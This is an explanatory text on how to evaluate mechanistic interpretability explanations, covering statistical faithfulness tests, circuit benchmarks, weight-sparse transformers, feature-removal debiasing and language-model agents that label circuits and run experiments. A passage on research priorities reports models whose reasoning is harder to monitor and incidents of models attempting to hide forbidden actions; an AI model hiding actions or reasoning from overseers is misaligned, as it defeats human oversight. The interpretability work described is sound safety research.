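Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a circuit fails on 1% of prompts, a test on 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of finding no failures. Even 300 prompts without a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1% for prompts drawn from the same source. That may be enough to support a claim about sufficiency, but not to justify editing a model that will answer millions of questions from people who may be trying to break it.

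### Replacing the threshold with a statistical test

Shi and colleagues, whose test for unnecessary edges was described earlier, also turned other requirements for circuits into hypothesis tests. Their strictest test of faithfulness checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to score higher on a given prompt. Suppose the circuit scores higher on 70 of 200 prompts. If the two were equally likely to score higher, the expected number would be 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. The circuit fails the test because 70 is more than four standard deviations below 100.

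A second strict test is to remove the circuit and check whether the performance of the rest of the model is statistically independent of the full model's. If the rest still does better on the prompts where the full model also does better, the circuit is missing something relevant to the task.

Shi and colleagues also propose looser tests. The circuit should be more faithful than most random circuits of its size, and removing it should do more damage than removing most random ones. These tests are much easier to pass because a random set of edges usually does almost nothing. In the animacy study, for example, the circuits were 86–94 percentage points more faithful than random edges.

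Two of the six circuits tested came from small models that researchers had built to contain a known algorithm, and these matched the ideal. The other four came from trained transformers and met the criteria to varying degrees. The indirect-object circuit, described earlier, failed all the strict tests. It is reassuring that the two built-in circuits passed, because this shows that a correct circuit can.

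However, the result of a strict test depends partly on how many prompts the researchers used. If the circuit scores higher than the model on 51% of prompts, a test on 200 prompts will almost certainly miss the difference, while a test on 20,000 will probably detect it. Nearly any simplified explanation will therefore fail with enough data. The first test also ignores the size of the differences, so circuit C in the table above, which overshoots on half the prompts and falls short on the other half, would pass it. Researchers should report the size of the difference alongside the test result.

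### Scoring circuits of many sizes

A comparison between search methods shouldn't depend on one cutoff, because one method may find better small circuits and another better large ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, from a tiny fraction of the edges to the whole model. It then calculates the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, and the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, where lower is better.

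For two invented methods, with straight lines joining the measurements, the areas might be:

| | No edges | 10% | 50% | All edges | Area under the curve | Area between the curve and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P, faithfulness | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Method P, distance from 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | | |
| Method Q, faithfulness | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| Method Q, distance from 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | | |

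Q does much better than P on the first measure because it finds parts that help with the task and leaves out parts that work against it. P does slightly better on the second because it stays closer to what the model does. The first measure is suited to finding the components that produce good performance, and the second to explaining the model.

The benchmark covers four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Attribution methods, such as EAP-IG, and mask-learning methods found the best circuits. A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer. The best method on that part learned directions from labelled interventions. SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons, which is further reason not to assume that a dictionary will improve an explanation.

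A method can score well on these areas while doing badly at every circuit size a person could read, because circuits with less than 5% of the edges cover only a twentieth of the horizontal axis. Seth and colleagues point out that the benchmark ranks methods on its own fixed tasks, so it can't assess a circuit for a new behaviour.

### Six checks on one circuit

CircuitKIT, the software library that Seth and colleagues developed, works on a researcher's own data and reports six checks instead of one score:

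| Check | What the researcher does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | Pushes everything outside the circuit towards its activations on the corrupted prompt | Faithfulness |
| Ablation | Replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros or averages | Faithfulness |
| Stability | Repeats the search on new samples of prompts | Overlap of the circuits, and rank correlation of the parts' scores |
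| Robustness | Rewords the prompts, adds irrelevant sentences or swaps in different names | New score divided by the original score |
| Baselines | Compares the circuit with random parts, and with the parts that have the largest weights | Ratio of the scores, and distance from the random average in standard deviations |
| Generalisation | Runs the circuit on a related task without searching again | Score on the new task divided by the score on the old one |

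Each check catches a different fault. A circuit that fits only one set of names can pass the first three checks and fail the fourth. A method that always returns the same useless parts passes the stability check but fails the comparison with baselines.

Four of the six checks are relative, so a poor circuit can do well on them. Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.30 on its own task and 0.27 on a related one. Its generalisation score is the ratio of the two, 0.90. A circuit with faithfulness scores of 0.90 and 0.63 has a lower generalisation score, 0.70, even though it is more faithful on both tasks. If random circuits have a mean faithfulness of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the poor circuit is also seven standard deviations above the random mean. The relative scores are useful only alongside the faithfulness scores used to calculate them.

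The library also does not report a faithfulness score when the full model scores nearly the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. It reports negative scores unchanged, because they mean the isolated circuit did worse than the corrupted run, which is worth investigating.

An optional seventh check is for claims about edits. Researchers repeat the search, make the intended edit with each resulting circuit, and score how consistent the circuits are, how large the effect is and how little it varies. They combine the scores using the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.41. The harmonic mean suits such claims because a large effect is of little use if it disappears when someone repeats the search. Seth and colleagues have not yet measured the combined score at scale.

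### Explaining a model down to its weights

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes one of the most demanding attempts at a complete explanation. The researchers trained new models that were easier to explain, instead of simplifying an ordinary one after training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

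To train a model like this, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually lowered the number over the first half of training. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code.

The researchers then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The mask replaced each removed node's value with its average over the training data. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one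 nonzero weight.

At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss. Removing a circuit from the intact sparse model made it much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

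2. Where the string should end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal. A positive signal makes the model write a double mark, and a negative one makes it write a single mark.

This explanation accounts for every weight in the circuit, including those that determine where the head attends, which an attribution graph leaves out. Its one simplification is to treat the signal the head uses to search for the mark as constant. When the researchers fixed that signal across all the training data, the loss rose by only 18% as much as when they removed it.

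A second circuit provides better evidence because its explanation predicted failures that nobody had noticed. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. In a simplified version, two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, and two among 80 tokens give 0.025. If the threshold is 0.05, the model should correctly close the shorter nested list with two brackets but incorrectly close the longer one with only one.

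As the explanation predicted, the full sparse model made this mistake on long lists. The explanation also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make the model close a simple list with two brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same trouble with long lists, so they may use a similar method.

The work still falls short of the standard set by causal scrubbing. One reason is that values the explanation treats as equivalent aren't always interchangeable. If a neuron is supposed to represent only "inside a string", how strongly it activates shouldn't matter. To test this, the researchers replaced the full range of each node's activations with two values. Performance held up on some tasks but not others. Some of the failures occurred because activation strength carries information, as in the bracket circuit, where it represents how deeply a list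 is nested.

The other reason is that the test is much harder to pass when values from unrelated text replace the activations of nodes outside the circuit. The researchers argue that averages are an acceptable substitute because unrealistic activations should damage a circuit's performance more often than improve it, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This argument is plausible for the size of a single circuit, but less convincing for comparisons between circuits, because the choice of ablation often leads to the wrong ranking.

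The researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day to interpret. For the bracket circuit, they merged some redundant parts by hand and rescaled the remaining ones to compensate. They are confident about the mechanism for strings, but only reasonably confident about the one for brackets.

The biggest limitation of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use. The researchers also had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

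They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. The results show that some of the sparse model's concepts carry over to the ordinary model, but not yet that the sparse model's circuits do.

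### Judging an explanation by its use

An explanation can be useful long before it is complete. Marks and colleagues showed this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with SHIFT, a method that removes unwanted features from a classifier.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. The usual fix is to add female professors and male nurses, but the researchers assumed no such examples were available.

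They instead found the features with the largest effect on the classifier's answer. A person looked at the texts that activated each one and marked those that were irrelevant to the profession, such as features for female pronouns. The researchers then set these features to zero and tested the classifier on balanced data:

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
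|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time. After retraining on the same biased data, the edited classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, though its accuracy remained slightly lower for the worst group, the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

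For this purpose, the researchers only needed to know which features affected the answer and roughly what each one represented, not how the features interacted or whether the circuit was complete. Their result supports a claim about this edit to this classifier, and they tested that claim directly.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to the method, because gender is easy to recognise in a feature's example texts and everyone knew it might be a problem. A reviewer is much less likely to catch an unwanted cue that has no familiar name. Retraining was also essential in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Removing features alone gave an accuracy of 76.0%, lower than the 90.2% of a simpler method that used a list of concepts chosen by people. Adding retraining raised accuracy to 95.0%.

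Edits to a general-purpose model need broader tests, because the same parts may serve other behaviours. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of other behaviours. If an edit changes the target by 0.6 and each of three other behaviours by 0.1, its specificity is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. If the same edit were tested on ten other behaviours and changed each by 0.1, its specificity would be 0.6/1.6, or 0.38. Scores are therefore comparable only between edits tested on the same behaviours, and even a high score doesn't rule out effects on behaviours that weren't tested.

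### Simplicity and unification

A complete list of a model's weights reproduces its behaviour perfectly but explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore argue that explanations should be judged on more than accuracy. They combine ideas from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science, including Thomas Kuhn's and David Deutsch's, into a list of explanatory virtues. A good explanation should make correct predictions, be hard to vary, be simple, and unify facts that previously seemed unrelated.

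Suppose a researcher has traced graphs of a model producing acronyms for 50 invented organisations. One explanation lists the features that produce each acronym. Another is a general rule that features for each word activate a feature for its first letter in the right position. The list may fit the 50 graphs slightly better, because it can record every exception. But the rule is shorter, applies to organisations the researcher hasn't tried, and would connect the acronym circuit to other tasks that involve first letters.

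But simplicity is hard to measure. The string circuit looks simple because it has nine edges, but an explanation with more edges could be easier to understand if they all follow one pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend work on a clearer definition of simplicity. They also see promise in compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than checking every input, while a wrong explanation will usually give a weak guarantee or none.

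A preference for simplicity can also mislead researchers, because training doesn't necessarily produce simple mechanisms. The OpenAI researchers accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description captures. Researchers can reasonably use simplicity to choose between explanations that predict equally well, but not to excuse a failed prediction.

Researchers can also test whether people understand an explanation. Barez and colleagues propose asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation. If they are right 60% of the time without it and 80% with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 20 percentage points. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may not help anyone else. But the studies measure a benefit that neither faithfulness nor the number of edges captures.

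### What a better explanation costs

Further work on a circuit takes time that researchers could spend on another one. Anthropic's researchers estimate that an experienced person needs one to two hours to make sense of an attribution graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each success takes four to eight hours of work on average, not counting tests that change activations.

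The published examples come mostly from that successful quarter, so they don't show how well the method works on a prompt someone else chose. This matters most in an investigation, where researchers have to explain a particular incident and can't pick an easier prompt. The researchers themselves judge what counts as "satisfying", and even a successful graph usually covers only part of the mechanism.

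The low yield is a reason to set a time limit in advance. A researcher might allow two hours for each graph, then switch to patching whole layers if most of the influence still comes from error nodes. It also makes sense to test the prediction the claim depends on before labelling the rest of the graph, because finding out early that it fails can save hours of work.

Some of the largest research teams have reconsidered whether to aim for complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but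 over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that researchers can no longer rely as much on reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that examine activations directly could catch problems that the text doesn't reveal. Another reason is that researchers increasingly need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing when it acted, or which part of the context led to its decision.

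*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models, takes the opposing view. It argues that full understanding is still a realistic goal, and that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests. It also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what a model is doing. The bracket circuit supports this point, because its explanation led the researchers directly to inputs on which the model fails.

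The two approaches suit different claims. To explain why a model hid a particular action, investigators may need only the few features that led to it and an intervention that confirms their role. A claim that the model would never hide an action covers inputs nobody has tested, so a backup mechanism missing from the explanation could make the claim false.

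## Using language models to label circuits and run the tests

A researcher typically spends an hour or two on an attribution graph, much of it reading what each feature responds to and sorting the features into supernodes. Language models can now do this for a few cents. Some research groups also have them propose what a component does, write the code for an intervention and decide whether the result supports the proposal. Labelling is safer to delegate, because a wrong label is a bad hypothesis that a later test can expose. When a model also designs and interprets the test, its mistakes can go unnoticed unless someone reads the experiments.

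### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling of neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, their system calculates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

Two neurons belong together if they are similar on both lists. The system measures the similarity of each pair of lists on a scale from −1 to 1, replaces negative values with 0, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Suppose "Dallas" activates two neurons in nearly the same way (a similarity of 0.9), but they promote different tokens (0.1). The ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18, so the neurons will probably end up in different groups. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups, but the researchers have to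 choose how many.

To label a group, one language model writes a description, and another uses only the description and the prompts to predict the numbers in the group's lists. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true numbers.

The researchers tried this on eight groups that people had already assembled for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An expert's descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.78 on average, and those from a specially trained Llama model scored 0.77. The expert's descriptions of what a group promotes scored 0.65, and Claude Haiku 4.5's scored 0.81. The comparison favours the language models, because the system generated 20 descriptions each time and kept the highest-scoring one.

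The researchers then ran the whole system on a set of questions about capitals and sorted the neurons into 64 groups. On the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, and setting most groups to zero hardly changed that. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", as expected if the model still identified the state but no longer looked for its capital. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", which could be the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels, although zero ablation can exaggerate effects.

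### Sorting written descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method on graphs from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions in three passes:

1. It forms and names groups from the 50 features with the most influence.
2. It goes through the remaining features 50 at a time. It adds each one to an existing group, leaves it out or, rarely, starts a new group.
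3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40–80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

The researchers compared the automatic groups with human groupings of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the group's one member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups, 81–83% for automatic groups of similar size, and 22% for random groups. In another test, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activate a member of the group, and it scored about 82% for both human and automatic groups.

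The automatic groups' higher score on the first test doesn't show that they are better, because GPT-5 mini formed them by comparing descriptions, and similar descriptions raise the score. People also group features that have different descriptions but play the same role on the prompt, such as the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan supernode. Such a group would score worse even if it explained the prediction better.

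Patel and colleagues also tested whether the method finds a known intermediate step. They wrote 100 questions about capitals. Half require the model to identify a state first, and the other half a country. The method produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, people found relevant features that the method had missed, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the state and country groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations raised it. The increase is the stronger evidence, because many kinds of disruption can make a correct answer less likely.

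The success rate may be lower for behaviours that nobody has studied. GPT-5 mini was instructed to preserve intermediate reasoning steps, which suits this task well. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. One likely reason is that the method ignores which features feed into which, and where in the model and the prompt each feature is active.

Labelling with language models also makes it practical to search many graphs for interesting ones. The researchers labelled 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, used GPT-5.4 to select ten for people to review, and found two of those interesting. In one, the model completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained river features, although the prompt doesn't mention water. The model could continue with "Fork of the Flathead River", and the researchers suggest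 that it was planning ahead. If the river features do lead to "Fork", suppressing them should make that word less likely.

### Labelling features with designed prompts

A description based on unrelated texts can miss what a feature does on the prompt under study. Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting, the method used for the state-capital swaps described earlier, instead measures how each feature responds to four or five purpose-written prompts. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on "is" at the end of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so it could have been a detector for the word "is". On the other prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", and its strongest response was on "the" just before "capital city", so the method labelled it "say capital".

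A language model writes the prompts, but fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles: detecting one word, detecting several related words, representing a relationship, or promoting a word. For example, a feature that responds most strongly to the same word on every prompt where it is active counts as a detector for that word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone who disagrees with a label can see which rule produced it.

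The automatic groups worked about as well as human ones in the only case where the researchers could compare them. They tried to change the answer to "Austin" on prompts about 49 other states by activating features from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human groups and none with random features. The features they suppressed came from automatic groups each time, so the comparison tests only the groups they activated.

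The automatic groups contained 458 features and the human groups only 21, so the human version achieved nearly the same result with a much simpler diagram. The rules may also need adjusting for other tasks. The researchers tuned the thresholds on pilot circuits without measuring how much the results depend on those thresholds. The method also relies on a list of English function words.

### Giving an agent the whole cycle

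An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as running code, and decide what to do next from the results. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent system called HyVE that explains a circuit one component at a time:

1. It plans and runs code to observe the component's activations or attention patterns, without changing anything.
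2. It proposes what the component does.
3. It predicts the result of an intervention, runs the intervention, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the proposal.
4. If the result refutes the proposal, it tries again with the failed proposal and the evidence against it in its instructions. It can make up to three proposals.

After working through all the components, the system assigns each one to one of five categories and describes the task that the circuit performs.

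To score the explanations against known answers, the researchers used 84 small transformers that others had trained to follow known programs, and labelled the models' 163 components. One model outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE found that an MLP layer's output was very different for "x" than for other letters, and proposed that the layer detects "x". It then swapped the layer's output for "x" with its output for another letter. This produced 97% of the expected change in one direction and 99% in the other, and the explanation was correct.

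The researchers tested four language models. Human judges rated the test plans for 17 of the components, and the other results cover the full benchmark:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
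| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The results for categories look better than they are. Three of the categories apply only to MLP layers and two only to attention heads. Always choosing the most common category for each type would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without any experiments. The descriptions are a better measure of understanding, and the best average score was only 0.59.

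Identifying the task is also weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because the agent sees five examples of inputs and outputs. The researchers gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model as HyVE but without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified as many tasks as HyVE, but it changed activations in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and inferred the task from the examples in the other four without loading the model under study.

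Most failures occurred during testing. In the sample that people checked, the proposals from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from the models' observations, but the tests often missed part of the claim. For example, one model proposed that an MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to change the layer's output on spam words, which could show that the layer matters but not that it combines information. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. If no proposal passes within three attempts, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, so readers need to know which explanations passed.

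### A circuit from an ordinary model

Khan and colleagues also applied HyVE to a published circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Some of its ten components have backups, and others seem to contribute to the answer but have little effect when changed. People rated the explanations:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
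| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small transformers but did worst here, because it often treated a component's correlation with the answer as evidence that the component caused the answer. This result comes from only one circuit, but it suggests that a good score on small, tidy circuits doesn't reliably predict which language model will do well on a real one.

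### Why matching a published explanation can mislead

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar agent on six circuits already explained in published papers. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. The researchers compared it with a system that gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. GPT-5 judged which of the published explanations each answer matched.

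The agent and the single-pass system both often agreed with the published explanations, but the agent did not do consistently better. Its extra experiments may still be useful, because scoring agreement with a published explanation doesn't measure whether a system ruled out alternatives, and a model can sometimes guess the answer from the task alone.

A model may also remember the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit without giving it tools, it listed specific heads and their functions. But during the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. To test whether it was relying on memory, the researchers mixed shuffled data into its experimental results. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled data made up more than 70% of the results, so memory can't fully explain its performance.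 Smaller amounts had little effect, which could mean that the model remembered the answer or that it could still detect the pattern.

The published answers can be wrong or incomplete too. One paper describes a head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head may behave more consistently on the prompts from the original study, but an agent shouldn't automatically lose marks for questioning the label.

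### Swapping components that supposedly share a function

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that doesn't need published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The test swaps the weights that determine where the heads attend and, separately, those that determine what they copy. It takes the average change in output as the distance between the two heads.

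A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, the researchers calculated

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to heads in its own group and b its average distance to heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. The score is negative if the head is closer to another group. They averaged the scores over all the heads in five of the six circuits:

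| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but usually worse than the published groups. The published groups don't score very high either. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but read information in different formats, so swapping them would break both. Conversely, two heads that hardly affect the output would seem interchangeable whatever they do. The test can help choose between groupings, but it can't show whether a group's label is right.

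### Newer models still misread their results

Newer models than the ones in these studies may write more reliable code. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent wrote its own test sentences and searched 131,072 SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represented a concept, such as text in Portuguese.

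The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that respond to the concept and not to similar texts, compared with 98.9 for features selected by experts. When the researchers used the chosen features to steer the model towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The steering gap is partly due to the set-up, because the agents' search tool measured activations but did not let them try steering, while some of the experts' features came from a public collection already used for steering.

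Some mistakes came from misreading the results, even when the test was good. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then chose a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). On another task, the same model correctly rejected a supposed cat feature because the feature also responded to "copycat" and "catalytic".

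### Automating a research project

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process, including the choice of hypothesis. Their system has separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, checking the results and deciding what to revise. It can use a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies and a library of 32 methods with working code.

In one project, the agents used Claude Opus 4.7 to study how Pythia-1B handles false beliefs. A prompt might say that James believes an event is in Los Angeles when it is really in New Jersey, then ask either where it is or where James thinks it is. Zeroing one attention head reduced accuracy on questions about the belief from 0.86 to 0.34. Zeroing three other heads reduced accuracy on questions about the facts from 0.78 to 0.21, but raised it to 1.00 on questions about the belief. Removing random heads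 had little effect.

Wang and colleagues call this a mechanism theory of belief, but a simpler explanation might be that the first head copies whatever answer appears in the prompt and the other three counteract the copying. A researcher could test this by repeating the ablations on prompts that mention a wrong answer without saying that anyone believes it.

GPT-5.6 Sol rated Mechanist's hypotheses as more novel, important and testable than those from Claude Code and another research agent, but these ratings don't measure whether the hypotheses are true. The researchers also gave each system the main claims of 16 papers and asked it to test them without seeing the papers. Human experts scored Mechanist's work at 83–92% for its use of data, design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 percentage points above Claude Code. This is good evidence that Mechanist can carry out a sensible experiment.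 But the claims came from published papers, so the test doesn't show how often Mechanist would reject a false one. The researchers recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success.

### What people should still check

The most useful checks are at the points where these systems fail:

- **The boundary of the circuit.** HyVE and the agent that Haklay and colleagues tested both received a list of components. They couldn't find a backup that the list left out, so the circuit still needs its own completeness test.
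- **Whether the test could refute the claim.** For each part of an explanation, a person should find the intervention that tests it. If the explanation says that a head copies a name, changing the name should change what the head writes.
- **The numbers behind the conclusion.** A person should compare the raw results with the agent's summary, especially for controls.
- **Failed code and rejected proposals.** The final report should separate explanations that passed a test from those left over when the agent ran out of attempts.
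- **Memory.** For a well-known circuit, researchers can ask the model what it already knows before giving it any tools. A familiar circuit is a poor test of an agent, even if the agent never mentions the paper.

Checking every component would use up much of the time saved, so it makes sense to check only those that the main claim depends on and a random sample of the rest. If 10% of the explanations are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one wrong explanation.
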